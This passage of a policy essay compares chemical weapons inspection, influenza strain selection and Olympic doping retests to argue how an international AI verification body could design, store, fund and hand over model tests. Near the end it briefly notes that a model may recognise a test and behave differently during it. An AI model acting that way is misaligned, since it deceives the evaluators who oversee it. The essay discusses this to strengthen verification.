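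A law can set minimum requirements and let companies offer more. It could require developers to give notice of a new model, provide query access before release and preserve their records. Contracts could cover interviews, on-site work and access to internal research. If a company withdrew its voluntary cooperation, the verifier would lose its best evidence but could still run its tests.

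## Other bodies whose subject kept changing

The test-ban body has hardly ever had to change what it looks for, so its record is a weak guide to handling fast change. Chemical weapons inspectors, influenza laboratories and anti-doping agencies have had to adapt more often. They replaced particular lists, strains or methods and kept most of the organisation.

| Field | What changed | Pace | What they replaced | What they kept |
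|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Nerve agents outside the treaty's lists came into use | One round of additions in 22 years | Entries in the lists | The general ban, the laboratories and their regular tests |
| Influenza | Circulating viruses evolve | A review every six months | Vaccine strains | Laboratories, virus sharing, meeting dates and the main test |
| Anti-doping | Detection methods improve | Useful new methods within four to eight years | Methods of analysis | Stored samples and the rules of the time |

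### Novichok agents and the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people or animals, including chemicals that nobody has invented yet. This principle is called the general-purpose criterion. The convention has three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons.

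Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations, for fear of exposing intelligence sources and helping others to make them. The convention's schedules, which list the chemicals it controls, therefore had a known gap from the start. States began to close it only after attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, in March 2018.

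The convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes, much like the test ban's. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reports that on 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. The Executive Council took the full 90 days it was allowed and recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019. Member states then had 90 days to object. Russia, whose rival proposal the Council had declined to recommend, objected in April.

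Russia's objection sent both proposals to the annual conference of all member states, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. After Russia dropped a group of chemicals that the secretariat considered outside the criteria for Schedule 1, the conference approved everything else by consensus on 27 November 2019. According to OPCW (2020), the changes were to take effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General notified the member states.

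The whole process took 600 days. Without the objection it would have taken about 360, which would still be too slow for a list of AI tests. One state could only delay the change, whereas any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, can block an update because the group decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues mention accusations that Russia has blocked updates this way.

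Two of the four new entries cover whole families of Novichoks. Another names a single compound, so a chemist could make an unlisted relative. Costanzi and Koblentz recommended widening that entry and adding another Novichok family that the states had left out. Months later, in August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories working for the OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the new entries but was not on the schedules, according to an OPCW statement in Diplomat Magazine (2020). The general ban still applied to it, and the laboratories could identify it.

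An AI agreement could be divided the same way, with a general ban on certain conduct and a list that only determines who must report what. The list would last longer if it named kinds of ability rather than individual benchmarks.

The months between the decision and its taking effect also mattered, because states did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia had announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok work began. An AI developer could delete a model much faster than anyone can demolish an institute, so a new duty to declare models would need to come with an immediate duty to preserve them.

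The Director-General also has a Scientific Advisory Board of independent specialists. After Salisbury, he asked it to collect published information on new nerve agents, and asked member states to share what they knew. The board's report is not public, but it reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, which helped the case for adding them to Schedule 1. The board can advise on the schedules but cannot change them. A former Soviet chemist had published the structures of these agents about a decade before the amendment, so better scientific advice alone would probably not have got them listed sooner.

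### Testing the laboratories

Adding a chemical to a schedule is useful only if laboratories can detect it. The OPCW relies on designated laboratories run by member states. The conference adopted the basic rules for them in May 1997, after four years of work by a Preparatory Commission. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the current conditions. A laboratory needs outside accreditation, must normally take a proficiency test every calendar year, and must have scored three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. If it fails a test, the Director-General stops sending it real samples.

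OPCW (2019) reported 22 designated laboratories in 18 states in July 2019, four of them under suspension. In March 2026 there were 29 in 24 states, also with four under suspension.

Each laboratory has 15 days to find the suspicious chemicals in six samples, as Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes. For the test that ran from October 2025 to March 2026, the organisers added seven chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which is both an ingredient and a breakdown product of mustard gas. OPCW (2026) gives the results for the 25 regular participants:

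| Grade | Chemicals identified with sufficient data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | Fewer than six, but more than half | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

Laboratories needed sufficient supporting data as well as correct answers. Hungary's laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its supporting data were insufficient for each of them. Nine laboratories lost credit for the same chemical for this reason. The strictness makes sense for a treaty body, whose findings have to convince a state that would prefer not to believe them. A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy before it can enter the next test.

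Good laboratories will sometimes fall short of this standard. If a laboratory has a probability a of earning an A in each test and b of earning a B, and the results are independent, its chance of meeting the three-test standard is:

a³ + 3a²b

A laboratory with an 80% chance of an A and a 10% chance of a B on each test would meet the standard about 70% of the time. A verification body therefore needs more laboratories than it expects to use at once.

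The laboratories also help run the tests. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the reports, so people outside the secretariat know how to make tests too.

AI institutes could take a comparable test. An organiser would train a hidden skill or tendency into a model, send copies to every institute, and grade each one on whether it found the hidden feature and how well it documented the finding. The organiser could hide something different in a newer model each year while keeping the same rules for grading and suspension. Grading would be harder than in chemistry because the organiser would not know everything the model could do, and so could not easily dismiss an unexpected finding as an error.

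The OPCW has been slow to extend its scheme to new kinds of substance. After ten years of preparation, it still had no official test for biological toxins. OPCW (2026) reports on a trial test for ricin, a plant toxin, which followed seven exercises and one earlier trial between 2016 and 2024. The trial was voluntary and did not count towards designation.

The OPCW's laboratory organises the tests. In 2023 it moved from an older building in Rijswijk to the new Centre for Chemistry and Technology, also near The Hague. Participants could discuss their preliminary results at the centre in February 2026, and the OPCW's *Call for Applications for an Online Proficiency Testing Course* (2026) invited analytical chemists to a two-week course run by the centre. The testing programme was already more than 20 years old when the centre opened, and it could move because it consisted mainly of procedures,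 trained people and a network of outside laboratories.

### One influenza selection

The World Health Organization's influenza network dates from 1952 and is now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so antibodies against last year's virus may not recognise this year's. Every February and September, WHO convenes experts to choose vaccine strains for the next season in one hemisphere. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) documents the choice for the northern winter of 2026–27:

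1. From September 2025, countries reported cases, and laboratories in the network examined viruses from patients.
2. Laboratories sequenced the gene for haemagglutinin, the surface protein that vaccines mainly target. In the H3N2 group of viruses, a new branch called subclade K had become the most common in many countries.
3. They tested the viruses against serum from infected ferrets. Serum contains antibodies, and the result, called a titre, is the greatest dilution at which they still block the virus. Serum raised against the existing H3N2 vaccine strain had a titre of 320 against that strain, but 40 or less against six recent subclade K viruses. Serum raised against a subclade K virus had titres of 320 to 1,280 against the same six.
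4. They repeated the comparison with 15 sets of serum from vaccinated people. Antibody levels against many recent H3N2 viruses were significantly lower than against the vaccine strain.
5. On 27 February 2026, WHO announced its choice.

National or regional authorities then decide what their vaccines will contain. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's regulator, published its own recommendation on 26 March in *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026). Manufacturers then produce the vaccine for autumn.

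The table shows the egg-based strains from four successive selections. It draws on WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025), the WHO announcement of February 2026 and, for the latest selection, CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*.

| Vaccine for | H1N1 | H3N2 | Influenza B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, 2025–26 | Victoria 2022 | Croatia 2023 | Austria 2021 |
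| South, 2026 | Missouri 2025 | Singapore 2024 | Austria 2021 |
| North, 2026–27 | Missouri 2025 | Darwin 2025 | Tokyo 2025 |
| South, 2027 | Missouri 2025 | Darwin 2025 | Tokyo 2025 |

At the last three meetings the experts had nine chances to change a strain and made four changes. The fixed calendar requires them to review every strain but not to replace it. An AI body could hold similar meetings to decide whether to keep, replace or retire each test. Retirement is part of the influenza process too. Nobody has confirmed a B/Yamagata lineage virus in circulation since March 2020, and since September 2023 WHO has advised that vaccines no longer need to include it.

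The laboratories, virus sharing, meeting dates and ferret test stay the same from one selection to the next. The ferret test uses a technique from the 1940s. WHO (2026) lists animal health experts as well as the network's laboratories among the participants in the September meeting. The participants also review bird flu and other animal viruses, and decide whether to prepare candidate vaccine viruses in case of a pandemic. An AI body could likewise prepare tests for abilities that no current model has.

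Manufacturing limits how quickly the network can respond. CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* reports that subclade K appeared too late to be included in the 2025–26 northern or 2026 southern vaccines. The northern vaccines were a poor match for the circulating viruses, yet they gave more protection than experts had expected. An AI test doesn't have to be manufactured, but designers still have to write it, try it out and measure how long people take to complete it. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would roughly triple in the six months between two meetings, so an AI body would probably have to meet more often.

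Countries have also had to renegotiate how they share viruses. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, objecting that companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. In 2011 WHO's member states agreed on a framework that links sharing potential pandemic viruses to receiving benefits, such as vaccines. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI agreements could also offer benefits to encourage states to join. It is less clear what would persuade a developer to share a model, because the developer could lose trade secrets, a risk that countries don't face when they send in viruses.

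### Retesting Olympic samples

Anti-doping laboratories can test old samples with new methods. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored samples since the 2004 Athens Games. The IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme* says the storage period rose from eight years to ten after the 2016 Rio de Janeiro Games.

| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at the time | 4,800 | 5,000 |
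| Samples retested | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found by retesting | 65 | 73 |
| Violations per 100 retests | 6.2 | 2.7 |

The Beijing test and sample numbers come from IOC (2017), and a later IOC update put the number of cases at 65. The London results are in *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022), from the International Testing Agency (ITA), which now runs the programme. The IOC withdrew 31 medals after the London retests. Most of the London cases depended on a method that did not exist in 2012. It detects long-term metabolites, which are steroid breakdown products that stay in the body for longer.

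The testers chose samples by risk, so these rates do not measure how common doping was. The choice of samples made a large difference. By March 2017, the IOC had selected 492 London samples for retesting, which had led to 40 sanctions. The roughly 2,200 others accounted for no more than 33. An AI body with an archive of old models could also start with the most suspicious cases.

Retesting uses up urine, so the IOC prefers to wait for a new method, or for the end of the storage period, unless it has a particular reason to test sooner. In the London retests, laboratories used new methods to look for substances that were already banned in 2012. Athletes can ask for an analysis of a second sample, which protects them against laboratory error.

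For the Rio Games, ITA (2026) reported ten positive findings in January, when the retests were nearly complete. The number may be smaller because of deterrence, better tests in 2016 or a different choice of samples. The legal process can outlast the storage period. ITA announced that a sports tribunal had disqualified the wrestler Soslan Daurov in September 2026 over a sample from August 2016.

### Stored model versions

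The AI equivalent of a stored sample is a stored model version, meaning a copy of the weights and the software, system instructions, tools and safety filters that ran with them. Evaluators can review what a model did from stored transcripts, but they need the stored version to give the model a new task.

Evaluators could use an archive of this kind to retest old models. If a model failed a test in 2026, they could try again in 2028 with better elicitation and find out how much the original test had missed. They could also run old models on new test suites to link scores across suites, which METR could not do for models that developers had withdrawn. A stored model cannot have learned the answers to questions written after its training ended, so its scores on them would be free of that kind of contamination.

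A later finding would often come too late to prevent harm. The IOC can take back a medal, but nobody can recall a model that anyone could download. Retests would be more useful for correcting test methods and deterring developers from making false declarations.

Storage itself is cheap. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, three copies of a trillion-parameter model, at 1,000 gigabytes each, would cost:

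3 × 1,000 × $0.02 × 120 months = $7,200 over ten years

Storing one hundred such models would cost $720,000. For comparison, the IOC approved up to $5 million to store samples from the months before the Games. Running an old model costs more than storing it. Sixteen chips at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $8,000 a week, and staff would also have to keep the old software working. The storage price also excludes the guards and security-cleared staff that a secure archive would need.

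Security is the stronger objection, because an archive of several companies' weights would be a target for thieves. An old model quickly loses commercial value, but one that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2036. A thief could also strip out its safeguards.

The verifier could reduce this risk by leaving the weights with the developer and keeping only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing any part of the file would change the code, so the developer could not substitute another model unnoticed. But the developer could still delete the file and say it was lost, so an agreement would have to treat such a loss as a violation. Alternatively, the verifier could hold an encrypted copy that opens only with two keys, one of which stays with the developer. That protects against theft from the verifier, but the developer could refuse to use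 its key.

In November 2025 Anthropic voluntarily promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping them would help a future verifier, but the promise gives outsiders no right to test the models.

An archive is useful only if it holds the right model. A developer could submit a weaker version than the one its customers use, as a cheating athlete might swap a urine sample. Evaluators could compare the stored model's results with the public service's on the same tasks, but only while the service was still running. Models that a company uses only internally would need checks on its premises.

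### Different kinds of change

Influenza, chemical weapons and doping change more slowly than AI, or at least differently. No one has found that any of them doubles in capability every few months. A new influenza virus differs from the old one but isn't several times harder to test, so laboratories can use the same method at a similar cost each season. An AI body that renewed its tests every six months would need tasks about three times as long as the previous ones. It could use regular meetings to decide when to renew a test, but it would also need funding for the work.

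People try to evade the other tests. Chemists can read the schedules and choose an unlisted compound, and athletes can time their doses so that a drug clears before a test. A nerve agent still gives the same reading in a practice sample as in a real one, and a virus doesn't mutate because a laboratory has started to sequence it. But a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A stored copy may do the same, so evaluators who retest it would still have to make the test look like ordinary use.

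## Handover and the length of the wait

An interim body can keep an asset useful for years and still lose it at handover. Bauer and O'Reilly point out that, under international law, the test-ban Preparatory Commission is a separate organisation from the one it is preparing. There must therefore be a legal way to transfer its property, contracts and records to the new organisation. The chemical weapons Preparatory Commission completed its handover in 1997, a little over four years after its founding, while the test-ban Commission has been waiting for 30 years.

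### Property, records, staff and rules

States founded the chemical weapons Commission by a resolution adopted in Paris in January 1993. The resolution transfers the Commission's property and functions to the permanent organisation, the OPCW, at the first conference of full members. The test-ban resolution also transfers obligations, and according to CTBTO, the test-ban Commission must recommend how to make the transition smooth.

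The chemical weapons states needed a separate protocol to work out the details. OPCW's *Matters Related to the Transfer of Property, Functions and Recommendations* (1997) contains the text they adopted on 14 May 1997:

- **Property.** All assets and liabilities passed to the OPCW, including intellectual property. The Commission drew up an inventory of movable items for the OPCW to accept.
- **Contracts.** The Commission had allowed for its own dissolution in every contract and, where feasible, had provided for the OPCW to take over. The OPCW could decline.
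- **Staff.** Nobody moved across automatically. The new Director-General decided whom to appoint, and those people kept the benefits they had built up.
- **Records.** The word appears in the protocol's title, but no article deals with records separately, apart from the financial accounts.

An AI body would need to be more careful about records. Its transcripts would include material that developers had supplied in confidence, and a developer could argue that it had agreed to share that material only with the interim body. Access agreements should therefore name the successor from the start.

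Rules remain drafts until the permanent members approve them. In the test-ban case, these drafts include the operational manuals, the list of inspection equipment and the agreements with host states. The conference can still change a draft manual even if the Commission has followed it for decades.

Membership also changes at handover, because a state can join a preparatory commission by signing but must ratify to join the permanent body. Russia, Pakistan and Iran had belonged to the chemical weapons Commission but had not ratified by May 1997. *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Kelle 1997) reports that they tried and failed to win the right to speak in all the conference's meetings. The convention also reserves staff posts for citizens of full members. Under similar rules, an AI body could lose its most experienced evaluators at handover if their home countries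 had not ratified.

The founders' choice of wording can depend on how long they expect to wait. In *Draft Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission*, Kenyon and Sims (2000) compared the resolutions for the chemical weapons and test-ban Commissions while drafting one for a planned biological weapons body, which states never created. They thought the chemical weapons Commission's brief statement of legal powers was enough for four years. They thought the test-ban version, which gave explicit authority to negotiate and conclude agreements, suited a longer life and operational work. They recommended the longer version anyway because it was more flexible. That is sensible for an AI body too, since broad powers do no harm if the wait is short.

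### The chemical weapons handover of 1997

The OPCW Preparatory Commission put off much of its spending until it knew when the Chemical Weapons Convention would take effect. Its *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) describes two phases. Phase I covered the secretariat's continuing work, with up to 123 staff. Phase II was to begin with the 65th ratification, which started a 180-day countdown to the convention's entry into force.

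That ratification came on 31 October 1996. The Commission could then add 106 posts, for a total of 229. In January 1997, 148 trainee inspectors began their courses, and by 11 April the Commission had filled 175 of the 229 posts. The Phase II budget added 30.4 million guilders for about six months to Phase I spending of about 27 million a year, roughly tripling the budgeted rate of spending.

The Commission had to start some work before the trigger. It opened its laboratory and equipment store in September 1996. Work on the permanent headquarters had begun that May, but the builders did not expect to finish until January 1998, about eight months after the convention took effect. In the meantime the staff used a building that the Netherlands lent free of charge and some rented space.

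A late surge in spending also depends on states paying promptly. By mid-April 1997, 97 of the Commission's 162 members still owed money for Phase II, totalling 11.3 million guilders, or 37% of that budget. The Commission had no legal means of penalising them. Kenyon and Sims did not consider this a serious problem over four years, but they preferred the test-ban rule, which suspends the vote of a state that is a year late in paying.

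By the handover the Commission had bought about 15,000 items of equipment, and trainees were using three-quarters of them. But its members had not agreed on a list of approved equipment. Kelle explains that without one, an inspected state could have rejected any item. China and India first wanted different lists for different types of inspection. They dropped this demand, but India still insisted that all the equipment be commercially available. On the last day of the conference, India accepted a compromise that gave states the right to familiarise themselves with equipment before inspectors brought it, and to refuse the equipment if they were denied that chance.

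AI evaluators could face the same dispute over the software they want to run on a developer's computers. A body might build and test the software and still be unable to use it. It should therefore let developers examine its tools, but not its secret test items, well before handover.

The Commission also passed on many unresolved questions. The Paris resolution had asked for 23 draft agreements and guidelines. Feakes and Kenyon (2000), in *The CWC Paris Resolution*, count ten that the Commission settled and 13 that it left unresolved, including guidelines for short-notice challenge inspections and for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons. The Commission had also identified 46 further issues. The table gives Feakes and Kenyon's approximate tally for 2000, which adds organisational and financial matters to the 23 drafts.

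| Origin of the issue | Total | Formally settled | Settled in practice | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris resolution | 36 | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| Added by the Commission | 46 | 12 | 10 | 24 |

The OPCW nevertheless began inspections in June 1997, within two months of the convention taking effect. Feakes and Kenyon found that experience made it easy to settle some questions that diplomats had debated for years, and showed that others needed no answer. Kenyon had led the Commission's secretariat, so he had reason to judge its legacy kindly. But Kelle, who was much more pessimistic in May 1997, also expected the new secretariat to find temporary solutions. An interim AI body could leave many procedural details open, as long as it had settled what evaluators may bring with them and what they may see.

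### Thirty years without a handover

The test-ban treaty also takes effect 180 days after the last required ratification, which would give the Commission in Vienna time to recruit some staff and update drafts, but not to rebuild a worldwide network of stations. So the Commission has to keep the network in good condition without knowing when, or whether, the treaty will take effect.

Its members disagree about how much to spend on maintaining the network. Mayhew and Höfter report that some states see it as provisional, meant only to qualify the stations for later use, and oppose maintaining it fully before the treaty enters into force. Others reply that neglecting it would cost much more in the end, and that it already produces valuable data. The evidence favors the second view, since the stations recorded all six North Korean tests during the wait. The chemical weapons Commission, by contrast,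 carried out no treaty inspections before its handover.

The budget has traditionally risen only with inflation, so money for renewal has to come from savings or special contributions. CTBTO reports that states gave up $9.9 million of their $26.1 million surplus from 2022–23 to sustain the monitoring network. The technical committee is now working out what the network will need from 2026 to 2048, by which time the interim arrangement could be 52 years old.

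### A model of cost and survival

A simple model shows why the length of the wait affects some assets more than others. It is illustrative and does not fit any body's actual accounts. Let K be the price of an asset, L its average useful life in years and m its yearly upkeep. Keeping the asset in working order then costs:

yearly cost = K/L + m

An asset that costs $15 million plus $0.5 million a year in upkeep works out to $1.5 million a year if it lasts 15 years, and $15.5 million a year if it lasts one.

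Now suppose that the body buys a stock of such assets once and never replaces any. If the stock loses its usefulness at a constant rate of 1/L a year, the share still useful after a wait of T years is:

share still useful = exp(−T/L)

| Average useful life | Example | After 4 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | AI test items | 2% | effectively none |
| 5 years | Computing hardware | 45% | 0.2% |
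| 15 years | Durable monitoring equipment | 77% | 14% |
| 50 years | Building | 92% | 55% |

The formula's main omission is renewal. With a 15-year life, it predicts that 14% of the original equipment would still be useful after 30 years. Yet the test-ban body had 91% of its planned stations certified at the end of 2025, because it kept repairing and replacing them. For a body that renews its assets, T works better as the time since renewal stopped. A two-year funding gap just before handover would leave only 14% of assets with a one-year life still useful, however well the body had maintained them until then.

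The model also treats losses as gradual and independent. In practice, a single new AI model can saturate many tests at once, and a government can interrupt access in a day. Assets depend on each other, since a secure site is of little use without evaluators. The model also holds K constant, although each new AI test tends to cost more than the last.

### A sample budget

An AI testing body with $100 million a year would have less than the test-ban budget for 2026, which CTBTO gives as $139.3 million, and more than the UK AI Security Institute's £66 million (about $88 million at an assumed $1.33 to the pound). CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* puts verification-related work at about 80% of the test-ban budget. At the same share, the AI body would have $80 million for its verification assets and $20 million for administration.

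The prices, lifespans and upkeep below are assumptions, chosen so that both plans come to $80 million. The staff line covers 160 people, who each cost $100,000 to recruit and train and $200,000 a year to employ, and who stay five years on average. Other amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Asset | Price | Life in years | Yearly upkeep | Yearly cost, 4-year wait | Yearly cost, 30-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
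| Full set of tests | 24 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Trained staff | 16 | 5 | 32 | 36 | 35.2 |
| Computing hardware | 40 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Secure building | 60 | 50 | 3 | 18 | 5 |
| Access agreements | 12 | 15 | 3 | 6 | 3.8 |
| **Total** | | | | **80** | **80** |

If the wait is short, the body has to pay for its durable assets within four years, so each year it bears a quarter of their price. It uses borrowed public tests for most of that time and buys one full set of its own near the end, much as the chemical weapons Commission delayed its inspector training. If the wait is long, it spreads the cost of the building over 30 years but replaces its tests every year. Tests take up 30% of the verification budget in a long wait, compared with 7.5% in a short one, while the building takes up about 6%, compared with 22.5%. Staff take up about 45% in both cases.

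A body facing a long wait could also put off work on its tests until ratification, which would save about $23 million a year. But its evaluators would have no current tests of their own to practise on, and 180 days might not be enough to build a full set. METR took almost ten months to go from version 1.1 of its suite to the harder tasks it reported in November 2026. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a few tests current in each subject and design the rest after ratification.

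Rising test costs could disrupt the long-wait plan. If the price of a full set of tests rose by 10% a year, it would exceed the whole $80 million after about 13 years. The body would then have to test fewer subjects, find cheaper methods or ask for more money. The test-ban record suggests that states would be slow to provide more.

Like the test-ban states, the founders will not know which plan they need. An AI body could start with the short-wait plan but avoid the largest purchase by borrowing or renting its building, as the chemical weapons Commission did. If ratification was not in sight after four years, the body could switch to the long-wait plan automatically, without waiting for its members to agree that the treaty was late.

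### What to pay for first

Advocates of better AI testing emphasise different assets but rarely compare the costs. The Network prioritises measurement, while the House of Commons committee and the Ada Lovelace Institute want legal powers of access. Wasil and colleagues call for strong technical expertise, which is an argument for investing in staff.

In Vienna, politics partly determines how the money is split. Mayhew and Höfter report that many states want a balance between the monitoring network, the data centre and on-site inspections, and between verification and other work such as training for member states. This balance helps keep states willing to pay, but it doesn't ensure that money goes to the assets losing value fastest.

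Access takes little money away from the other assets, at most $6 million a year in the sample budget. It mainly requires time, because laws and agreements take years to negotiate, so there is a good case for starting on it first.

The case for putting measurement first is that institutes can start on it without anyone's permission, as the Network's members did with their guidance. But unless handover comes soon, the tests will be out of date by then. Early spending on measurement therefore does more good if it goes to people who will still be designing tests several years later. The OPCW's experience also supports hiring such people early, since its staff and member states settled in practice some questions that four years of drafting had left open.
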